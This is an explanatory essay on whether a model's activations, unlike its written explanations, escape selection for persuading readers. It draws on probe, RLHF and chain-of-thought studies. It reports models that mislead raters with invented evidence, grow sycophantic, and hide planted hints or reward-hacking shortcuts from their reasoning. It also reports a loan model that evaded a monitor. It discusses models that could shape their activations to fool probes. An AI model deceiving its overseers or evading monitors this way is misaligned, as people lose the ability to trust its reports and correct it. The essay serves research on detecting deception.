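# Are neural activations free of the selection that shapes an AI's written explanations?

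## Written explanations and activations as two sources of evidence

A language model is an AI system that takes in text and produces text. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer, or whether the answer was honest, has two kinds of evidence. The first is written explanation, which is any text in which the model gives its reasons or describes how the world works. The second is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing its output. Studying these numbers is part of a field called interpretability.

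Anyone can read a model's written explanation, but it may be false, and developers often train models on how much readers like their text. People can't understand activations just by looking at them, but nobody rates activations on their appeal. Some people therefore argue for preferring activations as evidence, because training may have shaped the explanations to convince people, while there was no similar pressure on the activations. Most steps of this argument are disputed, and judging it takes some knowledge of how a model computes and learns.

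### How a model computes and learns

Modern language models are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. The network splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer combines the lists from the layer before, using numbers called weights that are fixed once training ends, and passes new lists on. These lists are the activations, and they change with every input. At a given layer, each token has one list, or vector, of *d* numbers (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). In a network with 40 layers and *d* = 4,000, a ten-token sentence produces 400 activations, or 1.6 million unlabelled numbers.

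Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training begins with random ones and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did. For predicting the next token, the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* was 0.5 the loss is 0.69; if *p* was 0.9 it is 0.11. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight the other way:

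new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI models train on billions or trillions of examples, and this training determines which patterns each layer picks out, without programmers specifying them.

The loss here depends only on the output, so it doesn't specify what activations in the middle layers should be. But backpropagation adjusts the weights in all the layers, so training still shapes activations through their effect on the output. Much of the dispute is about how much this indirect shaping matters.

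After this first stage, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, which assigns rewards to the model's outputs and makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's preferences, so a rater who finds a wrong explanation convincing will reward it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, used for mathematics and code, the reward comes from checking whether the answer is correct, rather than from a person who could be persuaded.

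Many current models also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the final answer. This complicates the division between text and activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that ordinary model output is under selection pressure to look helpful and harmless. In models trained to reason at length, though, it says reinforcement learning affects the chain of thought largely as it affects activations. The final answer is rewarded directly, and the reasoning is shaped only by how much it helps produce that answer.

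### Reading activations with a linear probe

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a small classifier that turns one activation *h* into one score:

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of numbers as long as *h*. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The single number *b* shifts the score up or down. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and a researcher used *w* = (1.5, −0.5) and *b* = −1 to sort statements, labelling them "true" if the score was positive and "false" if it was negative. If "Paris is in France" produces *h* = (2, 1), its score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. If "Paris is in Peru" produces *h* = (0.4, 1.2), its score is 0.6 − 0.6 − 1 = −1.

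To find *w* and *b*, the researcher runs statements with known labels through the model and adjusts the probe to lower its own loss, commonly log(1 + e^(−*y* × score)), where *y* is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. With *y* = +1 for true statements, the loss on the sentence about France is 0.20. It would be 1.70 if the score were −1.5. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting sabotage and deception, fits linear probes with this loss at six layers of a model, after dividing each activation by a fixed scale. Training changes only the probes' parameters and leaves the language model frozen.

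That separation goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who introduced the technique for networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, and they kept the probes' training from changing the network itself. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% near the input to 31% at the last point they measured. Training had directly targeted only the final layer, and they described the order that the probes found in the middle layers as a by-product. This is a good early example of activations carrying information that nobody had arranged for a reader.

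In the same paper, Alain and Bengio also probed a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and found that its random early layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The network had not yet learned anything about digits. A successful probe therefore shows that information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the network uses it or, in any sense, believes it.

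Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, Google's main language model. Their best probes roughly matched classifiers made from whole language models while using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. But probes fitted to short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them, so probe readings can be wrong even when persuasion plays no part.

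### Explicit theories, or knowledge read from a network

The choice between text and activations is pressing for anyone who wants an AI system that reliably tells people how the world is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Its world model would generate theories that explain the data in terms of cause and effect, and express them as logical statements in ordinary or formal language. Its inference machine would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded to pursue the idea, gives an example in which the query is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05.

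Written theories are supposed to let a person question any step and ask for more detail. The design also distinguishes "X is true" from "someone wrote X". Most human writing would enter the training data as "someone wrote X", leaving the system to weigh whether X is true. A user could then ask whether X is true, and training would have given the system no reason to answer with whatever people tend to say.

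The system would still be only partly interpretable. Its inference machine is a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues expect its quick answers to be generally hard to interpret. They compare it to a physicist who knows the laws governing a flowing liquid but predicts its movement using an intuition that the physicist could not put into words. They also consider the weights and activations of current networks uninterpretable by default, which helps explain why they want explicit theories.

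In a newer version of the design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add a requirement that training must never favour one candidate system over another because of the effects its outputs have in the world. A component called the Explainer proposes natural-language statements relevant to a question, and the system assigns each a probability. If this worked, we would not have to suspect the explanations, as we do ordinary model text, of being shaped to persuade, because no reader's reaction would have helped to produce them. That is a big assumption, since the paper is a formal argument about a design, and the step that sorts raw text into facts and reported claims exists so far as a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues also concede that representations never expressed in words could hold beliefs that the statements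 leave out. They argue that safety does not depend on closing this gap, because a dangerous hidden pattern would have to either show up in the explanations or produce many coordinated errors, which training penalises.

In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio also conceded that such a system might know things it doesn't report, though he said its confident answers would be trustworthy given enough data and computing power. When asked which part of the plan might prove hard, he said the meaning of the statements could drift from what the words ordinarily mean. A theory could then mislead people even if it looked readable.

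The other approach is to read a network's knowledge from its activations without working out how the network operates. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave an early reason to try this. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and a model trained to write what people rate highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect. They looked for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, without using true or false labels. In one test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the answers read from its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This shows that a model's text and activations can disagree, and in this case the activations were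 the better guide. But the model was imitating errors in its prompt and had not been rewarded for convincing anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same would hold for a model trained to persuade.

A mathematical result also gives a reason to look beyond a model's answers. It concerns "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers cannot check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but not sunshine. Training might produce a system that gives its honest best guess about the sunshine, or one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would accept. Both behave alike on every question the developers can check, so they earn the same reward.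 Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that no feedback-based training method that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. They say that their results also cover the Scientist AI.

The theorem's scope is limited by the words "only on behaviour", so it does not address evidence from activations about how a system computes its answer. Nor does it establish whether that evidence is any good. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee of honesty, so honest systems could still be common.

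### The argument and its weak points

With this background the case for activations can take a more exact form:

1. Selection partly shapes written explanations through their effect on readers.
2. No such selection shapes activations.
3. Whatever escapes such selection has no slant toward convincing readers.
4. The act of reading activations adds no such selection of its own.

"Selection" here includes training, choosing among models, and anything the model itself does, as long as it works through a reader's verdict.

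If all four premises hold, they support the weak conclusion that reading activations avoids one route to deception that written explanations leave open. They don't establish the strong conclusion that people who find the argument appealing often want, which is that activations show what the model believes, or even what is true. A network that has learned a popular misconception may encode it in its activations even if nobody was trying to persuade anyone. A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect what most people would say. A defender of the strong conclusion has to add that the model has a belief on the matter, that its activations encode the belief in a form the probe can detect, and that the probe has found this belief rather than something that tends to accompany it.

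Premise 1 is the least controversial, but it does not apply equally to all text. Readers' reactions have less influence on a chain of thought that no rater sees than on a polished answer, and the Scientist AI is an attempt to remove that influence entirely. To the extent that such text is not selected by readers, activations lose their special advantage over it.

The most common reply to the argument is that activations are learned too. This is true, but premise 2 claims only that activations aren't selected to persuade, and learning to predict the next token selects them for prediction. The reply must also show how a reader who rewards an answer shapes the activations that produced it. Whether such indirect influence counts depends on how one defines selection to persuade. A more direct objection to premise 2 is that developers could train a model against a probe's verdicts, so that its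 activations come to look honest to that probe. A model might also learn to set its own activations to influence whoever is reading them.

Premise 3 is less obvious than it sounds. Much of the text that models learn from was written to persuade people. A network that imitates this text could take on its slant even if no reader had ever judged the network.

Premise 4 faces two objections. The first is that readings can influence training. Alain and Bengio prevented the probe's training from changing the network, but a developer who sees a bad reading can still retrain the model and read it again. Premise 4 is safest for a held-out reading, one that never influences the training of the model being examined. The second objection applies even to held-out readings, because someone has to choose the layer, the labelled examples and the property to look for. A researcher who fits twenty probes and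 keeps the one whose results seem most sensible to her has selected a reading for its effect on a reader, even though the activations never changed.

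## What it means to be selected to persuade

The argument for activations depends on a contrast between evidence shaped by readers' reactions and evidence that isn't. An advertisement is clearly the first kind and a fossil the second. A diary or the inside of a network whose answers people rate is harder to classify, so the argument needs a definition that can settle such cases.

A channel is anything a reader consults for evidence, such as a written explanation, a neural activation or a thermometer. Each reader has a verdict function, a rule that takes what the channel carries and returns a conclusion such as "honest" or "deceptive". A channel is selected to persuade a reader if changing her verdict function would change what the channel carries.

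A channel was selected to persuade the rater if and only if training with some different rater would change what the channel carries. For example, two models could be trained the same way, except that one rater rewards explanations that sound confident and the other prefers explanations that admit doubt. If the models then explain their answers to the same question differently, their explanations were selected to persuade the rater.

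The question has to stay the same because a suspicious reader asks different follow-up questions from a trusting one, and so gets different answers even if neither has shaped the model. We also have to replace like-minded readers together. If three raters share the same tastes and the majority decides, replacing only one of them doesn't change the result, so replacing them one at a time would miss their combined influence.

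To be selected to persuade, a channel must also be the one the reader reads to form her verdict, and this condition matters more for activations. When a rater scores a model's answers, her tastes change the weights, and through them the activations, but she never looks at the activations. Training shapes them to help produce an answer she will like, but doesn't select them for how they would look to a reader. They are like a salesman's private notes. He writes every line to help him persuade customers, yet someone who finds the notes can learn a great deal from them, because he wasn't trying to convince anyone who might read them. But a salesman may sell more if he comes to believe his own pitch, and then his notes will contain the pitch too.

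### How a verdict reaches the channel

A verdict can shape an AI's explanations if it enters the loss or reward, if developers use it to decide which models to keep, or if the model forecasts it and adjusts.

A simple case shows how putting a verdict into the reward changes what a model writes. A common form of reinforcement learning penalises a model for straying from its starting behaviour. At its optimum, this training multiplies the starting probability of each text by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the text's average reward and a smaller β means a weaker penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model is equally likely to give its real reason or a flattering one, the rater approves of the flattering reason 80% of the time and the real one 60% of the time, and β is 0.1. The odds in favour of the flattering reason rise from 1 to e², or about 7.4, so the model gives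 it 88% of the time. If the rater instead approved of the flattering reason 30% of the time and the real one 90% of the time, the model would give the flattering reason about 0.25% of the time.

Developers can also use a reader's verdicts to choose which models to keep, without training on those verdicts. Suppose they have 100 models, half of them honest, and a reader who judges 90% of each kind correctly. They keep the 50 models that she calls honest, of which 45 are honest and five are not. This reduces the dishonest share from 50% to 10%. But the five dishonest models remain because she misjudged them, and if she judges them the same way again, she will catch none of them.

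Finally, a model that can predict which explanation a reader will find suspicious may write a different one, even if no earlier verdict trained it to fool her. Similarly, *Audience Effects in Territorial Defense of Male Cichlid Fish* describes how social animals may change their signals when unintended receivers are present. What the model writes depends on the verdict it predicts, so replacing the reader would change nothing if the prediction stayed the same. The definition therefore has to specify that the prediction changes along with the reader in the thought experiment.

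Rewarding a model and choosing among models are both feedback, because a reader's verdict changes the model that is read later. A forecast of that verdict can have the same effect before any reader has reached it.

### The path from explanation to reward

In the reward case, the explanation affects the verdict and the verdict affects the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave a general account of such chains. Their diagrams contain a decision *D*, a utility *U* that the agent tries to maximise, and other variables such as *X*. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on *X* if controlling *X* is a means of gaining utility. To test for this, take what the agent earns when it acts optimally. Then ask what it would earn if *X* took the value that some other decision *d* would have given it, while everything else stayed as it was. There is an incentive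 if, for every optimal policy (every best rule for choosing *D*),

E[*U* with *X* as *d* would make it] ≠ E[*U*]

where E means the average, given what the agent observes when it decides. Let *D* be the choice of explanation and *X* the rater's verdict. With the first rater above and no penalty for straying, the best policy always flatters and earns 0.8 on average. If the flattering explanation received the verdicts that the real reason would have received, it would earn 0.6, so there is an incentive. If the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, the two sides would be equal.

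Everitt and colleagues prove that this incentive can arise in a diagram exactly when a path of arrows leads from *D* through *X* to *U*. In their main example, a system recommends posts and its reward is the user's clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, which influence later clicks, so the system may increase its reward by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts may still change opinions, but this no longer increases the reward, so Everitt and colleagues count it as a side effect and not an incentive. The system still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks. Replacing a human rater with a program that scores explanations has a similar drawback, because the AI then has an incentive to write whatever explanations the program scores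 highly.

These diagrams show that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. They also concern the best possible policy, and training may produce something far from the best. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the definition used here. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three icy squares. It gets to the side it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other. If the cheese is on the right with 90% probability, the mouse finds it 70% of the time by heading right and 30% by heading left. If the cheese were instead more likely to be on the left, and the mouse learned of the change, it would head left. The definition of selection to persuade uses the same kind of test, but with the reader's verdict function in place of the cheese's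 location.

The result can depend on when the change happens. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only in combination with the process that created it, and they treat a trained policy with frozen weights the same way. A model's explanations can also be selected to persuade a rater who left the company before the model's release. Replacing her after training would change the explanations only if the model forecasts verdicts, so we have to imagine replacing her before training began.

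### Learned, intended, false and unfaithful

Training can shape a channel without selecting it to persuade. Alain and Bengio's probes found structure in the middle layers of an image classifier that came from training, but that training did not use any reader's judgment of those layers.

Selection to persuade doesn't require intention either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale of deception from research on animals. The stick insect is at the bottom, because its body fools predators without any action on its part. The paper puts image generators at the same level if they were trained until a second network couldn't tell their images from real ones. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden is higher up, though it may simply have learned that whining gets it outside. A poker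 player is at the top if she bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, and would play differently if she expected something else. All four can meet the definition of selection to persuade, but only the poker player needs to have planned anything.

Smith and colleagues want to detect deception like the poker player's, and they show how hard it is to identify. In one case they discuss, other researchers trained a model to assess loan applications. The model wrote a summary, and another copy of it used the summary to make the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the model planned this or acquired a reflex, though they would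 guess a reflex. Either way, the summaries were selected to persuade this particular monitor, since training against one that penalised critical language would presumably have produced different summaries.

Evidence selected to persuade can also be true. If a reader can check what a model writes, the best way to persuade her may be to get things right. Smaldino (2024), in *Signaling*, describes how tigers show other tigers their size by scratching marks high on tree trunks. The marks exist for their effect on rivals, and they are reliable because a small tiger can't reach that high. A thermometer hanging in direct sunlight gives the wrong air temperature, even though its reading wasn't selected to persuade anyone.

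Faithfulness is separate from selection. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the computation that produced the answer. A model that had only ever imitated textbooks might explain a sum by "carrying the one" while finding the result another way. Its explanation would be unfaithful, but not because of any reader's verdict. If a rater could see the computation and rewarded accurate descriptions of it, the explanations would be both faithful and selected. Activations can't be unfaithful in this sense, because they are part of the computation. They would still be part of it if developers trained the network to look honest to a probe, but they would no longer be good evidence for anyone using that probe.

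### Signals, cues and eavesdroppers

Biologists drew a similar distinction between signals and cues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* (2024) quotes John Maynard Smith and David Harper's 2003 definition of a signal as an act or structure that changes how other organisms behave, that evolved because of this effect, and that works because the receivers' response has evolved too. A cue also influences others, but it did not evolve to do so. Smaldino's example is an injured deer's limp, which shows a wolf that the deer will be easy to catch and does not benefit the deer.

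Applying this to AI is an analogy, though some researchers already use it for what AI systems write and do. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts a definition of deceptive animal signals to an AI sender and a human receiver. The definition requires the receiver's response to benefit the sender, which separates deception from error. For animals, benefit means evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure, but for an AI system it can mean success on the training objective, which developers design and can measure. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, also defines deception through a signaller, a receiver and a benefit, and sets aside whether the system has intentions. Smaldino says that signals can be selected through learning as well as through genes, and that biologists could revise their definition to include learned signals. None of these sources was discussing activations, so calling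 activations cues extends the analogy.

Cues can turn into signals. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives the example of dogs baring their teeth. On the hypothesis he describes, dogs at first did this only as part of preparing to bite. Other dogs that noticed could flee in time, and selection on both biters and observers gradually turned bared teeth into a threat display. Activations that developers read but never act on are like bared teeth that no other dog has noticed. If developers start retraining models because of what they read, the activations may stop being cues.

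Smit also describes a process in which a signal triggers a response that the receiver evolved for another reason. Female birds that look for red things because seeds are red may also be drawn to males with red feathers. Raters who learned from other people to trust confident, well-organised writing may respond to a model's text in a similar way. Such text isn't strictly a signal in Maynard Smith and Harper's sense, because the readers' response did not develop to deal with models. It can still be selected to persuade, since that depends only on the process that produced the text.

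Activations could also be compared to signals, because training shapes the activations in one layer by their effects on later layers, and shapes the later layers to use them. A researcher with a probe would then be eavesdropping, which *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes as third parties detecting signals intended for others. I think this comparison fits better than the limping deer, because activations, unlike a limp, have a use.

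Eavesdropping doesn't harm the evidence as long as it has no consequences for the sender. When it does, selection can suppress the signal, as it did in Pacific field crickets in Hawaii. Males sing to attract females, but a parasitic fly follows the song to find its hosts. On Kauai, a mutation that silences males spread to more than 95% of them in fewer than 20 generations, even though silent males lose their main way of attracting mates. *Temporal genomics in Hawaiian crickets reveals compensatory intragenomic coadaptation during adaptive evolution* attributes the spread to selection by the flies.

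Some males now produce a purring song instead. In *Responses of intended and unintended receivers to a novel sexual signal*, Tinghitella, Broder and colleagues (2021) found that females moved toward the purr in 19% of trials, compared with 78% for the old song and 9% for white noise. In the field, traps playing the old song caught 47 flies, and traps playing the purr caught one. The purr attracts far fewer females, but the flies almost entirely miss it. The loan summaries were similar in that the copy making the decision could use the critical language while the monitor overlooked it.

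### Natural and non-natural meaning

Another way to put the contrast is that activations have natural meaning and text does not, a distinction introduced in *Meaning* (Grice, 1957). If someone's spots mean measles, the person has measles. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, but the conductor who rang it may be mistaken. The rings have what Grice calls non-natural meaning, which requires, roughly, that someone intends to produce a belief in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. A photograph of a man being too familiar with Mrs X would make her husband suspicious even if he came across it by accident, but a drawing of the same scene would do so only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something.

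If activations have natural meaning, they can't mislead anyone, but only because natural meaning is defined that way. Spots with some other cause never meant measles, so a doctor still has to work out whether the spots she sees mean measles, and someone reading a probe's score has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser account by Andrea Scarantino, on which one thing can naturally mean another if it reliably indicates it. This account suits probes better, but an indicator that was reliable in one setting may not be in another.

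Evidence can also lack non-natural meaning and still be selected to persuade. In another of Grice's examples, someone leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder to make the detective suspect B. Grice denies that the handkerchief has non-natural meaning, because the person who plants it does not intend the detective to recognise the plan. But that person would have left something else if they had expected the detective to ignore handkerchiefs. A model that set its own activations to influence a probe would be planting evidence in much the same way.

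### Five test cases

A wall thermometer shows the same temperature whether the person reading it concludes that the day is warm or cold, so it is not selected to persuade her. The factory inspector rejected thermometers that disagreed with a reference instrument, and an inspector with other standards would have passed different ones, so by the definition the thermometer is selected to persuade the inspector. This does no harm, because the inspector's verdict depended on the real temperature. A channel can therefore be selected to persuade one reader and not another, and selection by a good judge can improve it. But if the first judge misses certain errors, a later reader who misses the same ones will be misled, even if her own verdict never influences anything.

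Smit lists blushing among the bodily reactions that evolution turned into signals. If he is right, blushes are selected to persuade, even though they seem trustworthy because people can't easily produce them on purpose. The selection would have happened over many generations, without anyone choosing to blush. Changing who sees a blush today might not affect it, but changing how our ancestors reacted to blushes would. Similarly, even if a model couldn't control its activations, training might still have shaped them for a reader.

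A private diary is not selected to persuade if its owner expects no one to read it. It can still be inaccurate, because she may be deceiving herself, or years of writing letters may have given her a habit of making herself look good. If she has that habit, her friends' reactions to the letters have slanted a diary they never saw. Under the definition, the diary still counts as unselected, because nobody's verdict on the diary itself shaped it. So premise 3, that whatever escapes selection has no slant toward convincing readers, needs its own evidence.

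Now suppose her brother starts reading the diary. If he reads it secretly and never reacts, the entries stay as they were. Once she finds out, she may leave out whatever she thinks would shock him, so a brother with different sensibilities would find different entries. If she wrongly believes he reads it, she will still write with his imagined reactions in mind. The diary is still ink on paper, but she now has different expectations about what will happen when someone reads it.

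If no one scores a chain of thought and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, training does not directly select the reasoning to persuade. If raters score the final answer, training may favor reasoning that helps produce answers that persuade them. In either case, the reasoning may pick up habits from text that raters did score, a possibility that experiments on unscored chains of thought have tested. Developers may also discard a model whose reasoning alarms them, and a model may tailor its reasoning to readers if it predicts that people will read it.

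The distinction is therefore between channels that get feedback, real or anticipated, and channels that don't. Activations that developers have trained to satisfy a probe belong in the first group, along with answers written to please a rater. Reasoning can belong in the second group, along with activations that nobody has trained against, if no reader's verdict has influenced it. So Premise 2 is partly a claim about how developers use their readings.

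## When written explanations are shaped by their readers

Someone rating a model's explanations can reward only what she notices. Correct explanations usually look correct, so her ratings often reward accuracy. But some wrong explanations look just as good, and she rewards them equally if she misses the error. This is the simplest case for premise 1, that written explanations are selected partly for their effect on readers.

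### How approval turns into convincing text

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters usually compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that scores each reply, so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply raters will pick. In a widely used version, the predicted probability that raters pick a reply scoring *g* points higher than the other is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)). If raters pick a flattering reply over a blunt one 73% of the time, the reward model learns a difference of about 1. The comparisons record only which reply raters picked, not whether they picked it because it was right or because it sounded right. Finally, developers train the language model to write replies that score higher.

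Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does to sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose a share *p* of the model's replies to some prompt agree with the false belief and the rest correct it. As in the earlier example of the flattering reason, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(*r*/β), with *r* now the reward model's score, and a smaller β lets the model stray further. If *m*₁ is the average multiplier for agreeing replies and *m*₀ the average for corrections, the share of agreeing replies changes by

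*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀)

So sycophancy rises exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. If a model never agrees with the false belief, *p* = 0 and training has no such agreement to reinforce.

Averaging e^(*r*/β) instead of *r* can change which replies training favors. Suppose half the replies agree with the user. One in ten of these is highly persuasive and scores 1, and the others score 0. The other half correct the user, and each scores 0.2. Corrections therefore score higher on average, and with β = 1 training reduces agreement from 50% to 49%. With β = 0.1 it increases agreement to 99.7%, and nearly all of that comes from the persuasive tenth. Raters can prefer accurate replies on average and still get a model that misleads them, if training pushes hard enough toward the few wrong replies that persuade them.

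The same thing can happen without retraining. A developer can generate several replies, score them all and show the user only the best. With the numbers above, picking the better of two replies reduces agreement to 30%, but picking the best of 50 increases it to 92%. The network's weights stay the same, and only the text that reaches the reader changes.

Blatant errors favor corrections. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply over the correction 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. The reward model averages log-odds, so the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, and corrections get the higher average score. Convincing text therefore has an advantage over accurate text mainly when readers don't notice its errors or don't much mind them.

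Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the truthful correction did on the rest. When they picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. This is close to the test in the definition of selection to persuade, because the selected text changed in whichever direction the scores favoured.

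It is less clear why raters would favour agreement. They may like replies that feel supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but haven't tested this.

### Experiments with human judges

Reward models only stand in for people, who might be harder to fool. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether they are. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In one of the story settings, evaluators accepted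 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained model had learned to invent more convincing evidence. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

These results now look weaker than they did. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models judging the answers never saw the stories. The language model saw only the opening of each story, and 86–88% of the examples didn't include enough of it to settle the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't tell when it did. They reran one of the settings with a newer model, gave the full stories to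 both the model and its judge, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaming its reward. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but it still didn't fall as reward scores rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose prompts were also sometimes cut short.

Chandna and colleagues agree that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They object to using this experiment as evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training. In the rerun, the text was selected to persuade but was mostly true, because persuading a judge who had read the story mostly required being right. Wen's team replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. This reply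 is unconvincing as a description of how developers train models on short stories. It is more plausible for work that raters can't check at all, because they are then in the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looked for subtler changes than wrong answers, counting empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). After reinforcement learning from human feedback, more than 80% of one model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. All four kinds of misleading language also became more common in a set of marketplace scenarios. A reader who checked only whether each sentence was true would miss much of this language.

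### Planted hints

In all of these experiments, a reader or a program standing in for one had scored the text. Researchers have also found that models leave important reasons out of their chains of thought, which people often cite as evidence that written reasoning is deceptive.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) planted hints in test questions, for example by adding "the answer is C" to the prompt, and compared each answer with the one the model gave without the hint. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, the model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer is 4, and it wrote a derivation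 of several steps with some made-up arithmetic to arrive at 4.

An older experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) used a less obvious cue. They reordered the answer options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

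Anyone relying on these explanations would misunderstand why the models answered as they did. If the raters who read the explanations during training disliked admissions of copying, the models would have learned to leave out the hint. But models would also leave it out if they merely imitated the worked solutions they learned from, which almost never include "someone told me the answer was 4". To tell these two causes apart, someone has to change what the reader rewards and keep everything else the same.

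### A penalty that reached the reasoning

An accident at Google came close to being this experiment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut the developers didn't intend. By mistake, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its chain of thought.

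According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

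The 61% drop is easy to misread because it measures vocabulary. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features typical of them did, so that every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. The model would still mention most of its shortcuts, but anyone who measured hacking by how much the model talked about it would think the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown.

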